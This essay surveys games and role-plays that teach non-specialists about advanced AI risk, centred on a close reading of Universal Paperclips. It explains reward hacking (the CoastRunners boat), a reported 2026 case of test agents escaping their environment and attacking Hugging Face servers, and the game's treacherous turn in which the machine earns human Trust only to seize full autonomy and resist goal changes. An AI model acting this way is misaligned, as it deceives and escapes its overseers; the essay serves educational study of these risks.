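# Games and simulations for teaching non-specialists about advanced AI risk

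## What these games are and what they try to teach

Universal Paperclips is a free browser game in which the player plays an artificial intelligence (AI) that makes paperclips. The first screen shows a counter at zero and a button marked "Make Paperclip", which makes one clip per click. The clips go on sale, and the proceeds pay for more wire. 50 Years of Text Games' *2017*, a history of the game, reproduces an early screen on which the player has made 37 clips, has 29 left to sell at 25 cents each, and holds two dollars. The obvious next move, once the player can afford it, is to buy an "autoclipper", which makes clips automatically.

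Universal Paperclips is the best-known of a small group of games and role-plays that try to explain the risks of advanced AI to people without technical training. Frank Lantz, then director of New York University's Game Center, released it on 9 October 2017, and about two million people played it. Some games in the group show how a capable system with a badly chosen goal could do great harm even though nobody intended any. Others are about the people around the system. In Intelligence Rising, for instance, players act as the companies that build powerful AI and the governments that have to deal with them.

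The games base their lesson about the machine on an idea from philosophy. The lesson is harder to teach than it looks, because most people already have a different picture of dangerous AI, usually from films, in which the machine is angry or wants power.

### The paperclip maximiser

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, discussed superintelligence, an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, so a chess computer does not qualify. He thought people misunderstand superintelligence mainly by assuming it would have human motives. They expect it to revolt because humans rarely make willing slaves, but he saw no reason why it should. It might want only to serve humanity, or it might equally have a goal that was "completely arbitrary, such as to manufacture as many paperclips as possible".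 Philosophers and AI researchers now call the imaginary machine with the paperclip goal the paperclip maximiser.

The harm follows from a few assumptions. Well-meaning programmers mistakenly give a machine a narrow goal, which counts only the number of paperclips made and gives no weight to anything else people care about. The machine is an optimising agent, meaning a system that chooses whichever actions it expects to score highest on its goal. *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?* (Chen, 2014) retells the stages for general readers. The machine first collects clips, then improves its own algorithm because a cleverer machine would get more of them. Later it buys and steals clips, and perhaps it ends by turning the whole earth into a factory. In Bostrom's version, the factories spread into space.

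A machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible could destroy a forest or a city without hating anyone, because either one adds to the count only if it is used as raw material. The machine would also resist people's attempts to change its goal, since a new goal could mean fewer clips.

Bostrom concluded in the paper that the overall risk seemed lowest if people built superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible", because it could help them survive other dangers, such as nanotechnology-based weapons. He worried about the choice of goal but did not argue against building such machines. Writers still disagree about exactly what the paperclip example was meant to show, but almost every game on the subject borrows something from it.

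### The claims underneath

The paperclip example assumes that a highly intelligent machine could pursue a trivial goal. Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that it could. His orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. The term "orthogonal" comes from geometry. If intelligence and goals are the perpendicular axes of a graph, nearly every point on it represents a possible agent. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean only skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. A car's navigation system, for example, may find an excellent route whether or not the driver ought to make the trip.

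Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very simple mind might not have the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a clever mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay clever for long. The thesis is also only about what is possible. Bostrom notes in a footnote that it does not imply engineers could easily give a machine whatever goal they liked.

The philosophers most likely to reject the thesis are those who believe that there are moral truths and that anyone who fully understands them is moved to act on them. On that view, enough intelligence should correct a bad goal. Bostrom replies that a system could plan superbly and still lack whatever faculty it takes to grasp a moral truth. This seems a fair reply for judging danger, since the harm comes from the planning. Armstrong defends a narrower version of the thesis in *General Purpose Intelligence*. Part of his case rests on AIXI, a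 mathematical model of an ideal agent. AIXI is impractical to build, but it shows that great intelligence and an essentially arbitrary goal can go together in theory.

The argument for fearing the paperclip machine needs instrumental convergence as well as orthogonality, because a machine that only wants paperclips might make them harmlessly. Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals would seek many of the same means, such as resources and staying switched on. Bostrom's example is the tax return. A pianist and a property developer have different goals, but both file because trouble with the tax office would get in the way of whatever else they want to do.

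A machine with a goal for the future is more likely to achieve it if it is still running then, so staying switched on is useful even if its designers gave survival no value. Keeping the same goal is useful too, because a machine that still aims to make paperclips tomorrow will produce more of them than one whose goal an engineer has rewritten overnight. Bostrom thinks that for software, keeping the goal is more fundamental than survival, since a program can copy itself and a copy with the same goal will do the work just as well. He is also wary of the word "drives", the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro's term for these tendencies, because it suggests an urge. A machine could protect itself only as a means to its goal, much as people file tax returns without any urge to, so a game that gives its machine a lust for power doesn't teach this argument.

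Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, accepts the argument for a machine with a fixed goal but disputes that machines must have one. He and his colleagues have shown that a machine unsure of what its user wants can have good reason to let the user switch it off. There is now also some evidence from real systems. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks got out of their test environment and attacked the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible to solve legitimately. Ajeya Cotra, a co-author of an outside investigation by METR and Redwood Research, said that the agents had put effort into better internet access and other general advantages without any definite idea of how these would help them cheat. This was one incident, and OpenAI had left the usual safeguards off for the test, but it fits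 Bostrom's argument more closely than any evidence a game designer could have cited in 2017.

Cheating of this kind is called specification gaming, or reward hacking, and it means scoring well on the literal measure of a task without doing what its author wanted. For example, a pupil who copies a friend's homework gets the mark without learning anything. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, and rewarded it for points. The program learned to circle through the same three targets, which scored more than finishing the race. Specification gaming doesn't require superintelligence, so it is the easiest of these ideas to demonstrate to sceptics. Few researchers doubt that it happens, but they disagree about whether engineers can keep up by patching each case as they find it. A 2022 proof by Joar Skalse and colleagues gives some support to those who think they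 can't. It shows that if a system may behave in any way, only a trivial measure is guaranteed to be safe from gaming.

### Why use rules instead of prose

All of this fits into a few pages, and Bostrom's papers are free to read, so the case for a game depends on what the game designer and scholar Ian Bogost named procedural rhetoric. This means making an argument through a game's rules rather than its words or pictures.

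Bogost opens the chapter *Procedural Rhetoric* with Tenure, a simulation that Owen Gaede made in 1975 for people about to become secondary school teachers. The player must get through a first year and win a new contract. In one run, a good student named Jack kept arriving late, and Bogost could ignore it, give Jack detention or talk to him privately. He chose to talk, which pleased a progressive principal, and learned that the mathematics teacher was holding the class past the bell. He then had to confront a colleague, complain to the principal or leave Jack to sort it out, and each choice would make someone think less of him. Gaede's point is that teachers can't keep school politics out of their teaching. Players can learn this without being told, by spending half an hour trying to keep a job under rules that make it true.

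Changing a game's rules can reverse the lesson it teaches. In *On What Makes Some Video Games Philosophical*, Mattis (2025) discusses The Landlord's Game, which Lizzie Magie designed to teach the evils of land monopoly. Players could rent property but not buy it. Monopoly was very similar but let players buy property, and it became a celebration of the successful speculator.

A game about the paperclip maximiser is meant to have the player act on the machine's incentives instead of reading about them. Bostrom wrote that the machine would sacrifice everything to its goal, and the player does this one sensible purchase at a time because the rules reward it. In *Frank Lantz* (2018), a Y Combinator podcast interview, Lantz explained why he thought a clicker game suited the theme. Clicker games consist of little more than a repeated action and a rising number, and players have no outside reason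 to want the number to rise, yet intelligent adults pursue it for hours. They are already using their intelligence in the service of an arbitrary goal, which is most of the orthogonality thesis. In PCGamesInsider.biz's *Going where no clicker game has gone before*, he called the result "playable philosophy".

It is a good argument from a designer about what ought to happen. But when the interviewer asked whether the average player takes such lessons away, Lantz conceded that he might be describing only what he wanted to happen.

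Mattis grants that a game's rules get part of their meaning from the text and pictures around them. Without the labels in Universal Paperclips, for example, the player would only be making a number go up.

Players can also spoil the argument by changing the rules. Mattis quotes a podcaster, Nate Heininger, who thinks hardly anyone learned about capitalism from Monopoly, because the game as written is so miserable for the losers that families soften it with house rules or never finish. Without a computer to enforce the rules, a group around a table has to agree to follow them, and Bogost remarks on how hard it is to get even a few people to carry out the same process repeatedly. Teaching about AI through role-play has the same difficulty, because people rather than software decide what happens next.

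Bogost also objected that serious games, meaning games made mainly to teach, train or inform, too often serve the institutions that pay for them. His example was America's Army, a US Army recruiting game that awards "honor" points for obedience and so presents the good soldier as someone with no politics. A game about AI risk is open to the same objection if its makers were convinced of the risk before they wrote the rules. When the world ends in such a game, the player learns what the rules imply, but the game cannot show whether real AI systems follow similar rules. Universal Paperclips is not quite a serious game by that definition. Lantz set out to make a clicker game because he liked clicker games, and only then thought of the theme.

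### A short history

Soldiers were the first to use such games. The Prussian army adopted Kriegsspiel, a map game with an umpire, in 1824. In the 1950s the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, ran games in which specialists played the governments of rival states. Computer games for teaching followed in the 1960s with the first version of Hamurabi, in which students managed the harvests of an ancient society. Another teaching game, Tenure, appeared in 1975.

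America's Army came out in 2002 and Bogost's book *Persuasive Games* in 2007. Clicker games descend from parodies. Progress Quest (2002) parodied role-playing games, and Bogost's Cow Clicker (2010) parodied Facebook games by letting the player click on a cow once every six hours. 50 Years of Text Games records that Lantz told Bogost how to make Cow Clicker more fun, and Bogost replied that Lantz was missing the point. Cookie Clicker appeared in 2013 and Universal Paperclips in 2017.

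Role-plays about AI companies and governments also date from 2017, and Intelligence Rising was one of the later ones. These role-plays became more widely used in 2025 and 2026.

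## Choosing the lesson, the audience and the kind of game

Before choosing or building a game, an organiser has to decide what it should teach. It is best to write the lesson as one sentence that a player could get wrong. "An agent can resist being switched off without wanting to survive for its own sake" is a good example, because people who know AI from films tend to believe the opposite. After the game, the organiser can describe a machine that did not appear in it, such as one that sorts post, and ask why it might stop an engineer from unplugging it. Players have understood the lesson if they answer that the machine can't sort post while it is off, but not if they answer that it is afraid of dying.

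"AI is dangerous" is not a useful lesson for a game. Many people agree with it before they play, so their agreement afterwards doesn't show that they learned anything. Someone who expects an angry robot will also agree as readily as someone who has followed Bostrom's argument. Nor does it help the designer choose rules, because any rule fits it if the game ends badly. The lesson about switching off, by contrast, requires a rule that stops a machine scoring while it is off.

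Survive99, a browser simulation, comes close to having that aim. Its maker writes in *I built a survival sim for AGI collapse* that people won't act until they "feel" the risk. Players face five scenarios, including losing work to AI. The maker reports that 80% of players fail that one and that nobody passes all five, but those figures depend on how hard the maker set the test and aren't evidence of anyone's chances in reality. The maker also asked readers whether the message was too gloomy or not gloomy enough, which is one of the few things to ask about a game meant to produce a feeling.

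A lesson should also stay useful as AI changes. In January 2018, The Verge's *An institute studying ‘existential risk’ has made a Civilization mod* reported a consensus that AI tools were too crude to match a smart rat. A game about why rivals skimp on safety would still be useful now, unlike one about what AI could do in 2018.

### A smaller subject: hiring bias

Survival of the Best Fit, a free browser game from 2019, is about bias in hiring software, not superintelligence. According to Waag's *Survival of the Best Fit*, a guide for people who might use the game at work, the game teaches that bias can do harm unintentionally, because an algorithm trained on biased records will repeat and amplify the bias.

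The player runs a start-up and picks staff from a line of CVs. As the company grows, the player has less time to read them, so the engineers offer to train a program on the player's choices and on data from Google, Apple or Amazon. TechTalks' *This online game wants to teach the public about AI bias* (2019) describes the ending, in which word gets out that the program discriminates against people from one city, a lawsuit follows, investors leave and the company closes. The game takes six minutes, according to a round-up of AI games by the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington.

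But the game ends the same way whatever the player does. After van der Laken (2019) recommended *Survival of the Best Fit* on his blog, a reader complained that he had hired only people from Blueville and the game had still ended with the news that he was discriminating against Blueville. Van der Laken tried it and got the same result. One of the makers replied that they had partly fixed the ending in advance, because it mattered more that new players understood the point than that the game responded to each hire. The maker explained that the bias in such a run comes from the big company's data.

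That explanation changes the lesson. For these players, the makers' own account supports "old records that I never looked at got into the machine". The Wilson Center instead drew the lesson "my own prejudice got into the machine", and described the game as amplifying the player's bias. An organiser who had asked only whether hiring software can be biased would not have noticed the difference. A designer can catch this kind of fault early by playing the game again with the opposite choices and checking that the result changes.

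Even so, the makers had an easier job than anyone designing a game about advanced AI, because they had to explain only one mechanism, and it already operates in real companies. The paperclip argument depends on several claims, some of them disputed, and a six-minute game can explain perhaps one.

### Comparing the formats

A short classroom exercise can teach a surprising amount if it focuses on one incentive. Suppose four teams play rival AI companies, and each secretly chooses a risk of 10 or 20. Each team's choice adds that many percentage points to the chance of disaster. If the world survives, the team scores the number it chose; otherwise it scores nothing. If everyone chooses 10, the chance of disaster is 40%, and each team can expect 6 points (10 points times a 60% chance of survival). A team that switches to 20 while the others stay at 10 raises the chance of disaster to 50%, but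 can now expect 10 points. Choosing 20 is better for a team whatever the others do, but if all four choose it, the chance of disaster is 80% and each can expect only 4 points.

In ten minutes, the class learns that competitors can each have good reason to take a risk that leaves them all worse off. The game doesn't explain why an AI would end the world, because its rules take that possibility as given.

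The two largest formats, group role-plays and crisis exercises, are easy to confuse. A group role-play such as Intelligence Rising covers several imagined years. In a crisis exercise, players respond to one emergency over a few imagined hours or days, often in roles close to their real jobs.

| Format | Playing time | Group size | Facilitator | Lesson it carries well | Lesson it carries badly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
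| Solo browser game | Six minutes to several hours | One | Not needed | How a goal or incentive leads a reasonable player into harm | How people bargain and misread one another |
| Modified strategy game | Several hours, sometimes 20 or more | Usually one | Not needed, except to help beginners | How AI safety competes with war and trade for a country's resources | Why AI would be dangerous in the first place |
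| Short classroom exercise | 10 to 30 minutes | Four to about 30, in teams | A teacher | One incentive, such as the pressure to take risks in a race | Anything that builds up slowly |
| Group role-play | Half a day to a day | About five to 20 | Essential, and should know the subject | How companies and governments react to each other | Exact causes, because a person usually decides what happens |
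| Crisis exercise | One to four hours | About five to 30 | Essential, with a prepared scenario | Who has the authority to act, and what they would need to know | How the crisis arose, because play starts after it has begun |

The times and group sizes in the last three rows are rough, since organisers cut these exercises to fit the room and the afternoon.

The audience may determine the kind of game, whatever the lesson. Someone who has never played a strategy game will spend the first session learning basics such as how to move settlers around a map. Officials may give up an afternoon for an exercise with colleagues but are unlikely to finish a long game alone at home. In Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), Ross Gruetzemacher, one of the people behind Intelligence Rising, says that players of its online version tend to lose interest or start answering emails, and that the game works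 better in person. He has run both versions, but this is an organiser's impression and he reports no measurements.

### Superintelligence in Civilization V

Civilization V is a commercial strategy game in which the player leads a nation from the ancient world to the modern one. In January 2018, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a Cambridge research group that studies threats to civilisation, released a free modification, or "mod", that adds superintelligence to the game. Shai Shapira made it, and Shahar Avin, a researcher at the centre, managed the project. Avin says in CSER's *Civilization V video game mod superintelligent AI* that they wanted players to experience the difficult decisions that would arise on the path to superintelligence.

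In *Civilization V*, players can normally win through science by launching a spaceship to Alpha Centauri. The mod replaces the spaceship with a superintelligent AI. Players research technologies such as "Machine Learning" and "Orthogonality Thesis" (Gamepur, *Civilization V Receives ‘Superintelligence’ Technology Mod From University of Cambridge*) and build laboratories that produce AI research points. The first country to collect enough points wins. But every laboratory on the map also adds to a shared counter of "AI risk", and if the counter reaches 800, a rogue superintelligence destroys humanity and everyone loses. Players can slow the counter by building safety laboratories or by paying small neutral states to build them. They can also negotiate AI treaties with rivals, according to a summary of Avin's talk in Civic Tech Field Guide's *Civilization V video game mod superintelligent AI*.

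The lesson, written as a testable sentence, might be "a country that pays for AI safety protects its rivals too, so each country is tempted to leave it to the others". The rules support this because the countries share the risk but only one can win. Avin told The Verge that he also learned from playing that a country stuck between two aggressive neighbours spends its resources on war and has little left for keeping AI risk down. A large strategy game can teach that better than a small one because it already includes wars.

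But the temptation doesn't always appear. Rock Paper Shotgun's *How the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's Civ V mod* describes a game played on a fairly easy setting, in which the reviewer was soon far ahead of the neighbouring countries. Military AI offered an advantage in war but added risk, and the reviewer didn't need it and could simply wait for the safety laboratories. A player in that position learns that a sensible leader is free to be careful, which is nearly the opposite of the intended lesson.

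The reviewer liked some of the rules, especially that players can research AI long before they can make it safe. The main complaint was that a player can watch the counter and stop building at 790, just short of the limit of 800, whereas much of the real danger is that nobody knows when a rogue system will become possible. The reviewer admitted that hiding the number might ruin the game. Slashdot's *Civilization 7 Captures the Chaos of Human History In Manageable Doses* repeats a Guardian report that one campaign of Civilization VI, the next game in the series, can take more than 20 hours, and few people would enjoy losing that much work without warning. A hidden limit would do no harm in a ten-minute classroom exercise. For a long game, a designer could compromise by revealing only that the limit is between 600 and 1,000.

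The reviewer also discovered only after finishing the game that its built-in encyclopedia contained the arguments for worrying about AI. The reviewer judged the mod neither much fun nor very instructive, but thought an in-game adviser who raised the arguments at the right moments would have helped.

Michael Cook, who built a game-designing program called Angelina, had a more basic objection. *We have to be twice as careful when talking about difficult topics* (2018), a MetaFilter discussion, quotes his blog post. Cook pointed out that the mod makes disaster certain unless players prevent it, rather than only possible, and that Cambridge's name made players more likely to take this as an expert finding. Avin told MIT Technology Review (*A game of Civilization may help people understand AI's existential threat*) that he knew the mod might feed people's fears, but that players also see the tools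 they have for reducing the risk. This is a reasonable answer to the charge of spreading despair, but it doesn't address Cook's question of whether the danger is as certain as the rules make it.

A mod also inherits the assumptions of the game it modifies. One MetaFilter commenter complained that Civilization makes every society develop the same inventions in the same order. A player who accepts this may assume that superintelligence simply comes after computers, which is disputed.

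### Browser games about running an AI company

Several newer games put the player in charge of an AI company. One of them is The Choice Before Us, which its designer, Nick, made for a contest held by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI. In *A browser game about AI safety*, he says he wanted something to share with friends and relatives who have heard of alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, but don't see why it matters.

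The player starts with a small research laboratory and soon faces a rival. The rival steals the laboratory's resources if the player builds too slowly, but everyone loses if the player builds too fast and neglects alignment. Later, the player can support or oppose a proposed safety framework. If it passes, the rival will probably cheat and have to shut down, but the pressure continues because by then the world depends on the player's medicines and materials.

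The player wins by building "tool AI", meaning systems of limited scope that help people without replacing them. The idea comes from *Keep the Future Human*, the Anthony Aguirre essay on which the institute based the contest. Aguirre argues that the danger lies in combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence in one system, and that useful tools do not need all three. The initials of those three words also spell AGI, the usual abbreviation for artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. One player enjoyed realising that they had been unlocking A, G and I separately and boosting each to level up. This is neat design, because the player puts the dangerous combination together before noticing what it is.

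The Keep The Future Human contest required entries to explore or illustrate the essay's key messages, so Bogost's worry about games that serve their sponsors applies to this game. Tool AI wins the game because the essay recommends it, and an organiser who uses the game should tell players this.

As the AI becomes more powerful, the game's interface starts to misbehave. Nick did this because he wanted misaligned AI to feel "a little unsettling, not abstract". This may well give players a sense of losing control, but it could also teach them the wrong cause. A misbehaving interface looks like a fault, whereas the paperclip maximiser does its damage while working perfectly. An organiser who wants to teach that a competent machine can be dangerous will have to explain the difference afterwards.

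In *Project Basilisk*, released in March 2026, the player is the chief executive of a company racing to build AGI first, and can cut safety work or ignore warning signs to keep investors happy. An efficient run takes about 100 minutes, according to motion-cactus (2026). An update at the end of March added a second part about alignment, in which the player decides how much autonomy to give the AI and can reach 15 endings.

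One commenter wrote that the game had made them look into the current state of AI. Another, writing before the alignment update, posted a long guide to winning that is almost entirely about customers, computing power and cash. That player had learned the rules very well, which at that stage mostly meant learning how to run a company.

*AI Lab* is less finished. Its maker, mmilovanovic87, who claims to be a professor of machine learning, has released the first phase as a free demo that takes 30 to 45 minutes. Players train models and lose revenue if they neglect alignment. The maker promises to add rival laboratories and regulators in the second phase, so the demo suits a lesson on how training works better than one on racing. People who would prefer to sit around a table could use *What could go wrong* (2025), a card deck by researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Cornell Tech. The Game Crafter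 sells it as a light-hearted way into discussions of AI safety, though the seller's page had no customer reviews.

### When the model is faithful and the game isn't fun

One independent developer built four prototypes of a strategy game about AI safety. None of them felt fun however he changed them, so he gave up on the strategy game and turned to a clicker game somewhat like Universal Paperclips.

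*How my view on using games for EA has changed* is his postmortem on an earlier game, which was meant to lead players towards effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money. He spent a year on the game, and about a thousand people played the main part of it. Reviewers praised its depth, but none of the ten players he interviewed reported any change in their thinking or behaviour. He concluded that he could have delivered the message with much less work by writing about it.

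Ten interviews can't rule out a small or slow effect. The developer recalled that games such as Final Fantasy VII had made him more concerned about global welfare, though much of that interest became concrete only after he discovered effective altruism. But after a year's work on his own game, he had no sign of success, and his advice is worth taking seriously when a lesson fits on a page.

A game that models AI risk faithfully tends to be less fun because players like to see what their choices do and to have a fair chance of winning. People who worry about advanced AI instead describe a situation where the warning signs are unclear, the consequences arrive late, and a careful company can lose to a careless one.

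*Making and Meeting Moloch*, the designer's account of making Project Basilisk, ranks the game's priorities as "Meaning > education > balance > fun". Nearly two-thirds of the first players left within five minutes, and after a day fewer than 1% had finished. On the download site itch.io, which lists *Project Basilisk* under the name monocular, one player objected that incremental games, which include clickers, are supposed to be relaxing.

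The designer considered removing the tension between safety and speed so that nobody could lose, but kept it because it was the lesson. Nearly half of the players who left, though, had clicked around, become confused and given up, so the designer added a tutorial. Players who went through it were four times as likely to finish as those who didn't, though some of that gap must come from keener players being more willing to do a tutorial. The designer later added a guided mode with hints and bonuses. Both changes made the game easier to learn without changing what it taught.

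A designer who bends the model for fun, as Nick says he did, can at least tell players where the game is inaccurate. Rock Paper Shotgun's reviewer would have accepted the visible limit of 800 if the mod had made clear that there is no such number in reality. A teacher has more freedom to keep the model accurate, because a class will put up with ten dull minutes that nobody would choose to spend at home.

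Occasionally a game rule is both faithful to AI risk and fun to play. *Two AI-risk-related game design ideas* proposes a mod for StarCraft, a competitive strategy game, in which players can build a supercomputer that summons a more skilled human player from the internet. The newcomer may secretly be trying to beat everyone, including the player who summoned them, but building research centres improves the odds of getting a loyal one. The designer doesn't have to simulate a mind cleverer than the players, because the summoned player provides one. The mod was only a proposal, and it would have needed permission from StarCraft's publisher.

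## Casting the player as the machine in Universal Paperclips

Frank Lantz's Universal Paperclips never tells players who they are. *The Ontology of Incremental Games* (Schmalzer, 2019) compares it with Lemonade Stand, a 1979 business game with a very similar opening. Lemonade Stand begins with "Hi!" and explains that the player runs a stand in a small Californian town. Lantz's game prints only "> Welcome to Universal Paperclips". On older personal computers, the ">" symbol meant that the computer was ready for the user to type a command. Here the computer has already filled in the line, and the player can't type anything.

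A player who hasn't read about the game can reasonably assume they are a person running a small factory. The first strong hint that they are the factory's computer comes after about ten minutes, and by then they have been pursuing the computer's goal without asking why.

### The business and the gifts

In the first stage, each clip uses an inch of wire, which the player has to buy. The player also sets the price of a clip, and lowering it raises a percentage labelled "Public Demand", so clips sell faster. The first AutoClipper costs five dollars. These rules make the player want money, although the large figure at the top of the screen counts only clips made. Money is the game's first instrumental goal, since the machine uses it only to buy wire and equipment. Rhizome's *Bostrom's Basilisk*, an essay on the game, notes that players have to retrain themselves early on to put clips ahead of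 wealth.

Once the player has AutoClippers, clicking by hand soon adds so little that playing mostly means deciding what to buy next. The sensible choice is whichever purchase will lead to the most clips, so the player is now behaving like an optimising agent.

At 2,000 clips, the game displays the message "Trust-Constrained Self-Modification enabled" and opens a panel of computing resources. The machine can now improve itself, but only as far as its human supervisors allow. The player can use each point of Trust to add a processor, which produces "operations" faster, or memory, which lets the machine store more of them. Research requires operations, so the player now wants a cleverer machine, as the paperclip maximiser did.

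The supervisors award a point of Trust at production milestones. According to the fan-written Universal Paperclips Wiki, these follow the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the two before it, starting with 3,000, 5,000, 8,000 and 13,000 clips. The first ten points take 89,000 clips, but thirty points take 1.3 billion. A player who wants Trust faster has to please people, and the research list soon offers ways to do it. The wiki lists what each one requires. "Yomi" is a second currency, which the machine earns by running tournaments between game-theory strategies.

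| Gift to humanity | Price | Trust earned |
|---|---|---|
| A cure for male pattern baldness | 20,000 operations | 20 |
| A cure for cancer | 25,000 operations | 10 |
| World peace | 30,000 operations and 15,000 yomi | 12 |
| A solution to global warming | 50,000 operations and 4,500 yomi | 15 |

Curing baldness takes fewer resources than curing cancer and earns twice as much Trust, so an efficient player does it first. Together, the four gifts earn 57 of the 100 Trust the player will eventually need. They do real good, but the player has no reason to care about anything except the Trust they earn.

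Before offering these gifts, the machine has to complete a project called Coherent Extrapolated Volition, which earns it one point of Trust. The name comes from a proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI risk researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who suggested that a superintelligence should aim at what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. The machine learns what people value and uses that knowledge to choose presents for them. It can understand human values, but its goal is still to make paperclips, because no rule makes those values count towards its score. This is the game's best illustration of the orthogonality thesis, because it answers people who expect a sufficiently intelligent machine to see that its goal is wrong.

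The HypnoDrones come next. An earlier project, which takes one Trust, uses sound frequencies "to influence consumer behavior". Developing the drones requires 70,000 operations, and the research list describes them as "autonomous aerial brand ambassadors". They do nothing until the player releases them, which takes 100 Trust. A player who is a few points short can make up the difference by giving the supervisors money. The first gift costs $500,000, and the price doubles each time.

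The player most wants people's trust just before the player stops needing it. Bostrom called this pattern a treacherous turn: a machine behaves well while it is weak because good behaviour serves its goal, and stops when it is strong enough to do without approval. The player follows the same course, though perhaps only to find out what the expensive item on the list does. That item's description is "A new era of trust", a phrase that also appears in the description of Coherent Extrapolated Volition.

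### Earth, the probes and the last clips

When the player releases the drones, two messages appear: "All of the resources of Earth are now available for clip production" and "Full autonomy obtained". The money, price and demand figures disappear, and the player now spends clips on nearly everything. A new technique lets the machine assemble its equipment out of paperclips. The first factory takes 100 million clips to build, while drones gather matter and turn it into wire.

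This rule makes the player want to invest. The total at the top of the screen doesn't fall when the player spends clips, and a new factory soon makes more clips than were spent on it. For the same reason, the machine in Bostrom's example would build factories before simply piling up clips. As the planet disappears, much of the player's attention goes to building enough solar farms to power the factories and drones.

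The next project, Space Exploration, becomes available only when no matter is left on Earth, so players who are curious about the next stage have a reason to want the planet used up.

In the third stage, the player launches probes that copy themselves. Each launch takes 100 quadrillion clips. The player divides a limited supply of Trust among the probes' abilities, such as speed, self-replication and protection from hazards. More Trust makes the probes more effective, but a small proportion of the copies stop working for the machine, which the game calls "value drift". Once there are a million of these "Drifters", the player can arm the probes against them. A screen from late in the game, shown in 50 Years of Text Games, lists 77.6 octillion descendants of the original probes, of which 5.9 octillion, or nearly 8%, had been lost to value drift.

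John Brindle points out in an essay for VICE that the player now has to extend Trust to the probes, just as the supervisors once extended it to the player. For an hour or so, the player has the supervisors' problem of getting work out of capable agents whose goals may change. The player also learns why a machine would care so much about keeping its goal. A probe that no longer values clips is worse than a lost one, because it competes for the same matter.

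Once the universe has run out of matter, the leader of the defeated Drifters sends a message that appears line by line in the list of upgrades. One line reads "You Are Obedient and Powerful". The Drifters offer the machine exile in a new world, where it can still have a purpose. If the player accepts, the game restarts with a 10% bonus to demand for clips or to creativity, another of the machine's resources. If the player refuses, the Drifters vanish and the only matter left for making clips is the machine itself.

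The player then takes the machine apart in order, starting with the probes, followed by the drones, factories, strategy engine, quantum computer, processors and memory. As each part goes, its panel disappears from the screen. The player is left with the button from the first minute of the game and enough wire for about a hundred clips, and presses the button until the wire runs out. Brindle had 92 inches of wire left, while Schmalzer mentions 120 clicks.

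The game treats the machine's own parts as matter it can use, and this rule makes the player want to finish the job. It illustrates the point about self-preservation that people find hardest to accept, which is that a machine can value its survival purely as a means to its goal. The machine has protected and enlarged itself for hours because a larger machine makes more clips. When its own body becomes the last source of wire, making more clips requires destroying it. A machine that valued its life for its own sake would have stopped. Brindle notes that the drives Stephen Omohundro described are no longer useful by this point.

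A discussion leader could also ask whether a true paperclip maximiser would accept exile. If its goal covers clips in any universe, exile should yield far more than it could make from its own memory chips. If only clips in this universe count, it should refuse. Brindle reads acceptance as admitting that the goal is arbitrary and treating it as a game, but the rules support either answer. The question suits a group because it shows how much "as many as possible" leaves unspecified, even for something as simple as a paperclip.

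### What the screen leaves out

Almost all of this reaches the player as labels and figures. For example, the player sees a percentage for Public Demand but no customers. Schmalzer argues that the figures in Lemonade Stand inform a human manager about the world, while those in Universal Paperclips represent the machine's picture of it, which contains only what is useful for making clips.

The reviewer in Rock Paper Shotgun's *Paperclips is a scary clicker game about an ambitious AI* raised demand to 886% and could not tell what that meant for the world. Brindle wondered in VICE what 30,000% would look like. Perhaps people wear paperclip jewellery and live in paperclip houses, and perhaps the economy collapses each time the price changes. The player never finds out, because the answer wouldn't affect production.

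After the HypnoDrones are released, even the percentage disappears. No message reports any deaths. Schmalzer says it is unclear exactly what happens to humanity, whereas Brindle says the player turns people into paperclips along with everything else on Earth. Both are interpreting a few short messages and a missing panel. The new display lists "Available Matter", which stands at 5.9 octillion grams in a screen from 50 Years of Text Games. Earth's real mass is about 6 octillion grams, so the displayed figure presumably includes any people still alive.

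This is an unusually efficient way to teach the idea of a machine's indifference. The player loses sight of people because the display has stopped listing them, and may not notice until later. A film would need to show the machine killing someone, and viewers would probably see malice in that. The game's interface also works perfectly throughout, unlike the glitching one in The Choice Before Us, so nothing suggests that the machine has broken down.

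But players learn from an omission only if they notice it, and a player absorbed in solar farms may never wonder where the customers went. An organiser can check by asking "What happened to the people?" and then "What on the screen told you that?" A player who answers that the machine no longer needed to keep track of them has understood the display, while one who answers that the drones massacred them is drawing on films rather than the game.

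### How a counter shows exponential growth

The final total is about thirty septendecillion (3 × 10^55) clips, slightly more than a single clip doubled 184 times.

If the number of clips doubled every minute, the game would last just over three hours. The player would reach the 2,000 clips that open the computing panel after 11 minutes. Space Exploration requires 5 octillion clips, which is 92 doublings, so the player would finish with Earth after an hour and 32 minutes, halfway through the game. At that point they would have made less than a billionth of a billionth of a billionth of the final total, and they would make half of all the clips in the last minute.

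These quantities look similar on the page, where the exponent changes from 27 to 55. Lantz has said that the human brain isn't designed to understand exponential growth intuitively, and that a clicker game lets people handle the numbers directly. A counter helps because players can compare it with their own effort. They know how long the first hundred clips took, and later they see the machine make more than that in an instant. The price of a factory they once had to save up for becomes negligible. The total also gets longer, from nine digits at the end of the first stage in Schmalzer's screenshots to 56 at the end of the game, and each new digit represents a little over three doublings.

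The best display for this is a small one in the third stage, which gives the percentage of the universe the probes have explored. It has twelve decimal places, all zero for a long time. Brindle describes a friend who had got used to the number never moving when it suddenly did. Over the next few hours, it rose quickly to 1% and then 20%, and the friend became quite emotional.

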